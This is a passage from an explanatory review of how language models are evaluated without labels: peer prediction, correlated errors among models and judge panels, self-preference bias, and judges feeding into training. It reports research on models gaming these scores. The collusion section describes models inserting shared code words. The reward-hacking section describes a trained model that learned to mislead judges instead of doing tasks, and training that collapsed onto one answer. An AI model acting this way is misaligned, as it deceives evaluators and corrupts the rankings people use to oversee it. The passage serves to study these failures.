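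Scoring two 8-billion-parameter models on about 37,000 questions with one 7-billion-parameter expert took 20 to 80 hours of GPU time, compared with 10 to 30 hours for an ordinary judge to evaluate one model. This is cheap compared with human grading, but GPU time rises quickly with the number of models, because two models form two source-target pairs and 20 models form 380.

### Other ways to measure shared information

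The average peer prediction score estimates mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable helps predict another. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) uses mutual information to score a model's judgments against reference judgments that need not be correct. Its results changed little when a smaller model did the scoring, unlike those of Qiu and colleagues.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) develops a version that needs no access to probabilities. A model called the critic sees two responses and decides whether they concern the same source text, such as the same news article. A critic that guesses scores zero, while one that recognises 80% of matching pairs and rejects 90% of mismatched ones scores 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7.

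The test covered ten sets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. GPT-4o-mini wrote them under about 30 instructions, some calling for faithful work and others for distortion or minimal effort. On the nine sets of translations and summaries, a pair of faithful responses outscored a pair with one bad response 70% to 77% of the time. On peer reviews, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The critic beat an ordinary judge on nine of the ten sets, although both used the same model and the judge could also see the source text.

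Without the source text, the judge gave invented conspiracy theories about news articles a score of 0.78 and human-written summaries only 0.12. The critic's scores were more sensible, but the critic also rated human summaries (0.64) below the model's faithful ones (0.70). Robertson and Koyejo say that their score measures "information shared with peers, not correctness", and advise against using it alone to rank models.

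### When most models believe the same false answer

A widely shared error can predict other answers as well as a correct answer can. Suppose eight of ten models wrongly answer "yes" to a question. The expert assumes that about 80% of models usually agree but has no information about which answer they will give, so it initially gives each answer a 50% probability. After seeing one "yes", it gives a 68% probability that another model will also answer "yes". Averaged over the other nine models, a model that answers "yes" scores 0.14, and one that correctly answers "no" scores −0.36. The scores would be the same if "yes" were correct.

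Subtracting the baseline reduces the reward for a shared error when the expert already predicts that error. If the expert already predicts that most models will answer "yes", another "yes" barely improves its predictions and so scores close to zero. But the subtraction does not reward the correct answer.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the score simply favours answers that resemble the majority's. The method still worked with models from different families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. However, the deceptive models had been told to lie, so these tests don't show what happens when honest models share a false belief. Such beliefs could produce the negative correlation in general knowledge, although it may have other causes.

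Prelec's method can favour a correct minority, as in the earlier example, because it also collects predictions of how others will answer. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used it to train a model to stop changing its answers to please users. Under pressure from a user, the model changed its answer 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. A variant that rewards agreement without a bonus for surprisingly common answers did not help. But the training taught the model to report what it believes, so a model with a false belief would still report it.

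*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that polling models for the most common answer did not consistently improve accuracy on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer. The study shows that agreement is often poor evidence of truth, though it did not test peer prediction.

### Collusion between the evaluated models

Both of Qiu and colleagues' theorems consider a model that lies while the others are honest, so they don't rule out several models gaining by lying together. In an appendix, the team varied the number of deceptive models among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest models scored higher when one or two of the four were deceptive,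 and the results were mixed when three were.

These models followed the same instruction but did not coordinate. Models that coordinate could exploit the score more directly. Suppose two models share a secret rule that picks one of 1,000 code words for each question, and both add that word to their answers. Without seeing the source's answer, the expert can't predict the word and gives it a probability of about 1 in 1,000. After seeing the source's answer, an expert that has learned the pattern assigns the same word a high probability in the target's answer. This can raise the score by as much as ln(1,000) = 6.9, ten times the reward for the helpful answer B in the earlier table, even though the code word carries no information about the question.

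Robertson and Koyejo's guarantee against manipulation does not cover this kind of coordination. They tested four simpler tricks, such as inserting short codes derived from the context. All four raised the scores, although the method could still tell faithful responses from bad ones at least 70% of the time. They did not test models that deliberately maximise their overlap with one another.

To prevent collusion among human reviewers, Miller and colleagues suggested funding each reviewer's payment from the others' payments, so that they can't all gain at once, or choosing the comparison reviewer at random after the reviews are in. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under Prelec's method, a large group that agrees in advance on a common answering rule can't earn a higher score for its answers than it would by being honest. Neither these defences nor this result rules out a few models colluding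 against the rest. Scoring each model only against models from other developers would make coordination harder, but it would not remove errors that models from different developers share.

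## Mistakes that models share

When two models give the same answer, most label-free methods treat the match as evidence that both are right. This evidence is weaker when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, about 94% of their matching answers are correct. If they err on exactly the same questions, they always match, and only 80% of the matches are correct, the same accuracy as either model alone.

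### A precedent from search engines

Researchers who compare search engines ran into this problem in 2001. At the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), research groups run their systems on the same topics, and human assessors decide which of the returned documents are relevant. In *Ranking Retrieval Systems Without Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan (2001) replaced the assessors' judgments with random selection. They pooled the top documents from every system, drew some at random and treated those as the relevant ones. A document that ten systems had returned was in the pool ten times, which made it more likely to be drawn. The resulting rankings correlated with the official ones but did not predict the top systems well.

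Aslam and Savell (2003), in *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems*, found out why. They measured the similarity of two systems by dividing the number of documents that both returned by the number that at least one returned, then scored each system by its average similarity to the others. These scores correlated at 0.92 to 0.98 with the lottery's and matched the official scores slightly better than the lottery's did. Aslam and Savell concluded that the lottery had measured "popularity" instead of "performance". Most systems were reasonably good, so being similar to them was usually a good sign. But a system that was better because it worked differently lost credit for every relevant document that the others had missed.

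The problem is worse when the best system is unusual. *A Case for Automatic System Evaluation* (Hauff et al., 2010) repeated the test on 16 TREC datasets. The lottery ranked the best of 129 systems 113th on one dataset, but correctly ranked the best of 66 systems first on another. Its rank correlation with the official ranking was almost the same on both (0.54 and 0.56), so nobody could have detected the failure from the correlation alone. The best systems were misplaced most when people had given them a lot of help, for example by reordering the results by hand, which made their output unlike that of the automatic systems.

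Documents returned by many systems are still more likely to be relevant, as Sakai and Lin (2010) confirmed in *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Assessments*. Counting how many systems returned each document predicted the official rankings of the systems as well as any of the more elaborate methods did. Sakai and Lin proposed using such a ranking as an early forecast, because participants in one competition had waited four months for the human assessments.

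### How copied models change a ranking

Language models in a pool can make the same mistakes if some of them are copies of one another. Suppose five models answer questions with two possible answers. Model A is right 90% of the time and model B 80%. The other three are copies of model C, which is right 70% of the time. Errors are otherwise independent.

| Model | True accuracy | Average agreement with the other four |
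|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.68 |
| B | 80% | 0.65 |
| Each copy of C | 70% | 0.82 |

Each copy of C agrees with A on 66% of the questions, with B on 62%, and with the other two copies on 100%. A majority vote also fails, because the three copies always outvote A and B. A tester who treats the majority answer as correct therefore scores C at 100% and A at 66%. If the tester removes two of the copies, average agreement puts the models in the right order again, with 0.70 for A, 0.68 for B and 0.64 for C.

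Inexact copies can also overtake A. Three separately trained models with C's accuracy do so once they agree on more than 72% of the questions, compared with the 58% expected if their errors were independent. At 72% agreement, the correlation between their errors is 0.33, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same questions.

The ranking reverses because some models share more errors than others. If every pair in the pool had an error correlation of 0.33, the average agreement would be 0.77 for A, 0.76 for B and 0.73 for each C, which is the right order. A model is most at risk of being ranked too low when it stops making a mistake that the rest of the pool still makes, because it loses agreement on the questions where it is better.

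### How often models make the same mistake

The largest study of the question, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Elliot Kim and colleagues, covers more than 350 models. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

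Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a larger effect than company on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer about 13 points more often than two average models, even if they came from different companies. On Hugging Face the difference was 5 points. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the effect of accuracy. If the official answer is wrong, two models that give the correct answer appear to share an error, and such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors.

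A tester who keeps only one model per company can still end up with two that are alike. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Newer tests show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. So the best model was right and the majority wrong on at least 6% of the questions, and a ranking by agreement would have counted those correct answers against it.

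Models also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong.

Choosing models from different families does reduce the correlation, but it may hardly reduce the number of shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain this with a formula. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of r, the share of questions that both get wrong is

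p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models are each wrong on 30% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 16.6% of questions. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5%. Lowering both error rates to 25% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it from 16.6% to 13.0%.

The team tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models and measured how often both models accepted the same false claim. They read the models' verdicts with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairs from different families had a lower correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% compared with 9.8%). With another type, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9% compared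 with 8.4%). The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of the two models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

Gorbett and colleagues also show that a tester can prove without labels that two models share some errors. The tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The check could prove that at least 2% to 11% was false. Like any consistency check, it misses consistent errors, here the cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

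### How many votes a panel is worth

Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding judges to a panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each question, Kohli treated the most common answer from 100 people as correct.

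Averaging k independent judges divides the variance of their errors by k. If the judges have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of r, averaging divides the variance only by

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The average correlation on the main dataset was 0.391, so the panel's nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

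Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if each judge had kept its error rates but made its errors independently. The table includes a shorter version of the same task (SNLI), a task about choosing the better explanation (AlphaNLI) and pairs of answers in which one is known to be better (RewardBench).

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
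|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main dataset) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because a tester needs labels to know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on the main dataset, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random.

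Shared errors also made unanimity weaker evidence that an answer was right. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions in the main dataset, and they were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on more than 99.9%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456. Who developed the judges explained little of the correlation. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models.

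An average correlation does not reveal how often a whole panel fails at once. Imagine two pools of three models that answer four questions:

- In one pool, all three models get the first question right, and a different pair gets each of the other three wrong.
- In the other pool, all three models get the first question wrong, and a different single model gets each of the other three wrong.

In both pools, each model is wrong on half the questions, and any two models in the same pool are both wrong on a quarter, as expected if their errors were independent. But the models in the first pool are never all wrong on the same question, while those in the second are all wrong on a quarter of the questions.

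Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems graded by a program. All 67 failed the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, some of which may have faulty answer keys. The figure also counts a problem as a shared failure even if the models' wrong answers differ. Different wrong answers would not mislead a tester who counts matching answers, so shared failures do less damage on open-ended questions than on questions with two or three options, where wrong answers are more likely to match.

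### Why there is no single count

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 newer judges, more than three times as many as Kohli, on the same kinds of language-inference questions. Counting right and wrong answers as Kohli did, they found that the panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes, depending on the dataset, so the additional judges had added almost nothing.

Other measures gave larger counts. Kohli's measure only marks a judge as right or wrong. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% over the three possible answers, it treats a judge that picks the second answer the same as one that picks the third. Li and colleagues therefore compared the panel's division of votes with the human division. By this measure, the 32 judges came as close to the human division as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people would. When the team instead measured how much the judges' departures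 from the human answers varied, the panel was as varied as 4.2 to 6.5 people.

The count of about two votes is relevant for deciding which of two answers is right, but closeness to the human division matters more for predicting how divided people will be over an answer. Variety among judges doesn't guarantee success at either task, since judges can differ from one another and still all be far from the human answers.

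### Whether the shared errors are really errors

These panel studies rely mainly on questions that people dispute. If 45 of 100 people choose "neutral" and 40 choose "contradiction", nine judges that all choose "contradiction" count as making the same error, although 40 people agree with them. Kohli chose a third of the questions from those with the most human disagreement.

Disputed questions account for part of the effect. By the same formula, ten randomly drawn human answers to each question are equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so disputed questions alone reduce a panel's effective number of votes by about half. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 between people, but the correlations between models on the same datasets were 0.33 to 0.39. On the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 votes. The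 low count on RewardBench and the shared failures in mathematics also come from tests where people's opinions matter less.

Shared mistakes are harder to dismiss when models grade essays or conversations. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted grade and writes no reasoning. When Jev was confident and wrong, the other judges gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected such different designs to make different mistakes. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

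However, on six of those seven datasets, Jev and the other judges all gave lower grades on average than people did. The human graders may have followed conventions that weren't in the written instructions, such as forgiving small slips in a learner's essay. If so, some of the shared "errors" would come from reading the same instructions more strictly. This has little effect on a ranking if it lowers every model's grades by about the same amount, but it can change the ranking if some models make more small slips than others.

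### The case for varied panels

A panel worth two or three independent votes can still be better than one judge. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each of its members. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Mixing models can also cancel opposite biases, as it did with length preferences in CoEval's panel. Chen likewise found that when models were equally good, groups with less correlated errors did better.

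Choosing the best model from each developer does not guarantee a varied panel. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families, the panel's worth fell from 2.18 votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard questions.

Replacing a strong judge with a weaker one that makes different mistakes can therefore help. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and tried every way of replacing one or two. In all eight tests, some replacement made the panel both more accurate and more varied. When they chose the most varied panel that was also more accurate than the original, variety rose by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. To form these panels, they removed judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy and added judges ranked between 15th and 32nd.

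The gains in accuracy are probably smaller than they appear. The team used the same 1,000 questions to pick the best of thousands of possible panels and to measure the improvement, so some of the gain may be luck. The method also needs human labels to measure both accuracy and how the judges' answers differ from the human ones.

### Modelling what the errors have in common

A tester can also keep the same panel and try to remove the shared influences from its scores. *CARE* does this without labels by analysing how the judges' scores vary together. One version separates patterns that affect the panel more widely from links between particular judges, such as two models from one developer. It treats the strongest of the wider patterns as quality and the others as biases, such as a preference for long answers. It then gives the most weight to the judges whose scores follow the quality pattern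 most closely. Across 12 public benchmarks, CARE reduced the error of the combined scores by as much as 26.8%.

Kohli doubts that such methods can overcome the problem. Established ways of weighting the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have if the judges' errors were independent, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights. A less stable method that accounted for the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. Kohli did not test CARE, so his results justify caution about it but do not refute it.

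CARE's assumption that quality is the strongest shared influence is reasonable when a pool contains both good and bad models. It is less safe for the leading models, whose answers may differ little in quality but a lot in length. If most judges prefer long answers, CARE could then treat that preference as quality, as the judge-aware ranking method could. The researchers suggest two remedies. The tester can look for the pattern that affects all the judges most evenly, though this would not help if they all share the preference for length. Alternatively, the tester can have people rate a small set of answers to show which pattern is quality.

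## When judges help to build the models they grade

A judge and a model can make the same mistakes by accident, because both learned from similar text. They can also do so because the judge is grading its own answers, or because the model learned from the judge's answers or scores. If developers throughout a field build the same judge into their systems, an earlier test showing that the judge agreed with people may no longer apply. In all these cases the ranking becomes partly circular, because models rank higher for being similar to the judge.

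### How an author's name changes the verdict

Knowing who wrote an answer may affect how a judge rates it. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write a short blog post each on ten topics. The three models then judged all 30 posts with no names, with the true names and with two sets of false names.

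When the posts carried no names, each model chose its own as the best of three 45% to 50% of the time. With the true names shown, Claude chose its own post 60% of the time and Gemini chose its own only 11% of the time. When Claude's posts carried Gemini's name, Claude voted for them only 18% of the time. Changing the names shifted vote shares by up to 50 percentage points, but ratings of qualities such as coherence by at most 12 points. The test covered only ten topics, so the exact percentages are not reliable. The shifts seem to reflect reputation more than self-preference, since the judges, including Gemini, tended to favor work labeled as Claude's and mark down work labeled as Gemini's.

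Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed reputation and writing style as cues for the judges. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The same models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. Calling a selection "your own" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its rating by 0.43 points, regardless of which model had made it. On research proposals, the "your own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the rating for feasibility.

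Hiding the authors avoids this problem, but seven of the ten judges still gave their own selections higher ratings on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, though nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything one of two grades. The average self-preference was then close to zero.

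That average is only partly reassuring. Individual judges still differed a good deal in how they treated their own work, and a ranking depends on which judges are on the panel. The adjustment also used the judges' ratings as the measure of quality, so it could not detect a preference that they all shared.

### When a judge is right to prefer itself

A strong model should often prefer its own answer, because its answer is often better. Researchers can separate this justified preference from bias only if they know which answer is right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the key results come from cases where exactly one of the two answers was right.

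On mathematics, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts in its own favour were correct, but when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose a judge's own answer is the right one in 95 of 100 comparisons. If the judge votes for itself in all 95 and in four of the other five, 96% of its votes for itself are correct, yet it chooses its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer is wrong. A judge that always voted for itself would still be correct in 95% of cases, so a high share of correct votes for itself is weak evidence of fairness.

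The 86% may not show favouritism either. If a judge got a question wrong, the question is probably hard for it, and it may fail to recognise the right answer no matter which model wrote the wrong one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that favours itself should choose its own wrong answer more often than the other model's.

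After this correction, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained across 37,448 comparisons, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference varied between models. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B favoured its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers by 0.3 percentage points. The difference for Qwen2.5-72B was 19 points, but that figure is based on only 50 questions.

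A judge that fails to recognise its own mistakes can distort a ranking as much as one that favours its own answers. Suppose a judge and a rival model each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, but never the same ones. On the rival's 10 mistakes, the judge identifies the right answer and votes for itself. On its own 10 mistakes, it picks between the two answers at random, so each model gets 5 votes. The judge beats the rival by 15 votes to 5, although the two are equally accurate and the judge does not favour its own answers.

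Models can still favor their own answers when the criteria are simple and objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether answers met requirements that a program could also check, such as containing no commas or passing a software test. On the programming tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. The ratio is this large partly because GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly and therefore hardly ever passed another model's failure. For instructions such as avoiding commas, its ratio was 1.5, and the margin of error was wide enough to include no bias.

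In a medical test with more subjective criteria, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did, a difference that could decide the order of leading models. On the instruction-following tasks, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

No program can check subjective criteria, so researchers compare a judge's assessment of its own work with other models' assessments. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), for example, used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the reference. These models may share some of the judge's biases.

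### Models that learned from the judge's answers

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one, and the larger model may later judge the smaller one. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this arrangement helps the smaller model. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and the three large models then judged the copies against one another.

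For each pair of judges, the team compared the win rate a judge gave its own student with the average of both judges' win rates for that student. With GPT-4o and Gemini, the judge's own figure was 23.6% above the average. If the two students were equally good, each judge would have picked its own student about 62% of the time. The bias is common but not universal, since the team found no measurable effect with GPT-4o and Llama.

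The effect weakened as the model that wrote the training answers became less closely related to the judge:

| Who wrote the student's training answers | Judge's excess preference for the student |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model that had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| An older or newer series from the same company | 2.8% |

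Hiding names does not solve this problem. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as chance. But the answers did carry traces of their origin, because a small text classifier could tell with 82% accuracy which of the three teachers a student had learned from. In a follow-up test, rewriting the answers to change their style reduced the GPT and Gemini bias from 17.5% to 9.0%.

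The bias fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the students learned from the large model's choices between pairs of answers instead of copying its text. It grew with the share of the judge's text in the training data and did not disappear below any threshold. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so a tester may not know which models in a pool are the judge's students.

### Training a model to raise its score

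In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each one and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the score comes from a judge, the model learns whatever the judge rewards, including the judge's mistakes. The same is true when the score measures agreement.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by sampling 32 of its answers to each mathematics problem and rewarding those that matched the most common one. At first, accuracy on unseen competition problems roughly doubled, and with two of the three training sets it matched the best result from training on the official answers.

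With the third set, which had 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. By then the model was ending its replies with nearly the same answer to every problem, which guarantees agreement. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going better than ever. The model's behaviour also suddenly diverged from the original model's, which could serve as a warning that doesn't require labels. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of labelled questions to decide when to stop training.

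The early gains and the later failure have related causes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most common answer to a question pushes its probability towards 100%, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 40% of its tries, with the rest spread over several wrong answers. Training can raise that 40% to 100%. On another question, a wrong answer may lead with 40% while the right one has 30%, and training then removes the right answer altogether. Accuracy improves as long as the majority is usually right. Beyond that point, the model can gain further reward by learning to give every question the same answer. In one run described in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), the model's most likely answer ended up being the same letter for all 64 questions, and accuracy was 12%.

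How often this happens depends on the model and the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), the reward for matching the majority rose while performance fell for Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics and Qwen2.5-1.5B on science. A small model specialised in mathematics remained stable in that subject. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies when majority votes can replace verified answers, and examines whether the errors in a batch of rewards have something in common. Scattered errors can largely cancel out, whereas shared ones push the model in the same direction every time. According to the paper's review of earlier work, researchers have not settled when label-free training works.

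In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the truth, because essays and advice have no official answers. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its grades, which ran from 0 to 9, and then trained three other models to earn high grades from the smaller judges. When the smaller judges graded without reasoning first, their grades for most of the trained models climbed to 9, while gpt-oss-120b's grades rose and then fell. Using larger judges of this kind delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

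When the small judges reasoned before grading, the strong judge's grades also kept rising, most steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. But one of the trained models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to mislead judges about the quality of its replies instead of doing the tasks. It did this in all 100 examples the researchers inspected. Rewriting the strong judge's instructions to guard against this did not help.

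The trained model also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, although it had never trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts. On creative writing it beat the comparison model 89.6% of the time, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Using a judge that played no part in training is therefore an imperfect safeguard. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the result does not show that every judge would have made the same mistake.

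Testing the small judges on existing answers did not reveal that training with one of them would produce a misleading model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the largest judge that did not reason scored 0.88 for agreement with the strong judge, and the judge used to train the misleading model scored 0.86. The test used ordinary answers, but training then produced answers unlike any in the test.

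Improving a judge automatically can go wrong in a similar way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that reduced a judge's average error from 0.96 to 0.92 points on a five-point scale by deleting the grading instructions. The software then recorded a middle grade for everything.

### When a whole field adopts the judge

No single developer has to set out to exploit a judge for a leaderboard to become circular. Dietz (2026), in *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, describes how this can happen in search and in systems that write answers from retrieved documents:

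1. Researchers compare a judge with human assessors on the systems that exist at the time, and find that they agree.
2. Developers discover that the judge's signal improves their systems. They use it to reorder search results, for example, or to filter training data.
3. Most systems on the leaderboard now contain the judge's signal, and the judge rewards them for it.
4. The leaderboard ranks systems by how closely they match the judge, so a worse system can take first place.
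5. The scores still look healthy, so more developers adopt the signal.

Dietz illustrates the circularity with BM25, a classic method that ranks documents by their keywords. If a tester defines the relevant documents as the top 20 that BM25 returns, BM25 gets a perfect score whether or not people would find those documents useful.

Dietz accepts that building a judge into a system often brings real improvements. When researchers used a language-model judge to reorder the results of systems that had entered competitions, human assessors also found the new results better. But a real gain can still produce a wrong ranking. Suppose people are satisfied with 60% of one search tool's results and 66% of another's, and the judge's scores match these figures. The first developer then adds the judge to its tool, which raises human satisfaction to 64% and the judge's score to 80%. The leaderboard now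 puts the first tool ahead, although people are still more satisfied with the second.

Testers usually try to protect a leaderboard by using several judges, choosing them from different model families, varying the instructions or keeping the labels secret. Dietz argues that developers can build any of these safeguards into their systems too. They can train a system against a panel as easily as against one judge, and judges from different families were still trained on much of the same text. Developers cannot do the same with human judgment, because a person cannot be a reusable part of a system.

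This argument is about what can happen and does not establish how far any existing leaderboard has drifted. A developer who doesn't know which judge a tester will use cannot copy it exactly, but the success of Liu and colleagues' model with GPT-4.1 shows that training against one judge can be enough to mislead another. Developers can also train a model to imitate old human judgments, so Dietz wants testers to collect fresh ones on the current systems in every cycle.

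A judge can also become outdated even if no developer trains against it. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On difficult mathematics problems, all nine combinations of judge and training method were less accurate on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining the judges on newer answers improved their accuracy on such answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

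### The judge as a ceiling

When a model's verdicts serve as the answer key, no system can score higher than that model. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, makes this argument about search engines, drawing on his experience with the 2001 lottery that turned out to measure popularity. Search engines and assessors both predict which documents are relevant, and an evaluation compares the two sets of predictions, treating one as correct. If that set comes from a language model, the evaluation measures how similar each system is to that model.

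Suppose a judge decides correctly whether a document is relevant 90% of the time, and a tester uses its decisions as the answer key.

| System | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 100% | 90% |
| Strong system whose mistakes are unrelated to the judge's | 95% | 86% |
| Copy of the judge | 90% | 100% |
| System that repeats the judge's mistakes and adds a few of its own | 88% | 98% |

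The measured ranking is almost the reverse of the true one. The judge's mistakes lower the scores of the better systems but not those of the weaker systems, which repeat the mistakes. Researchers have also proved that a judge weaker than the models it grades can reverse their ranking.

Human labels also limit the level of performance an evaluation can measure, as Soboroff acknowledges. He finds this acceptable in search because the aim has been to build systems that understand documents as well as people do. A language model is a strange standard to aim for, because anyone who trusted its relevance judgments could use it as the search engine. Running it on every document is too expensive now, but Soboroff expects better hardware and smaller models to solve that.

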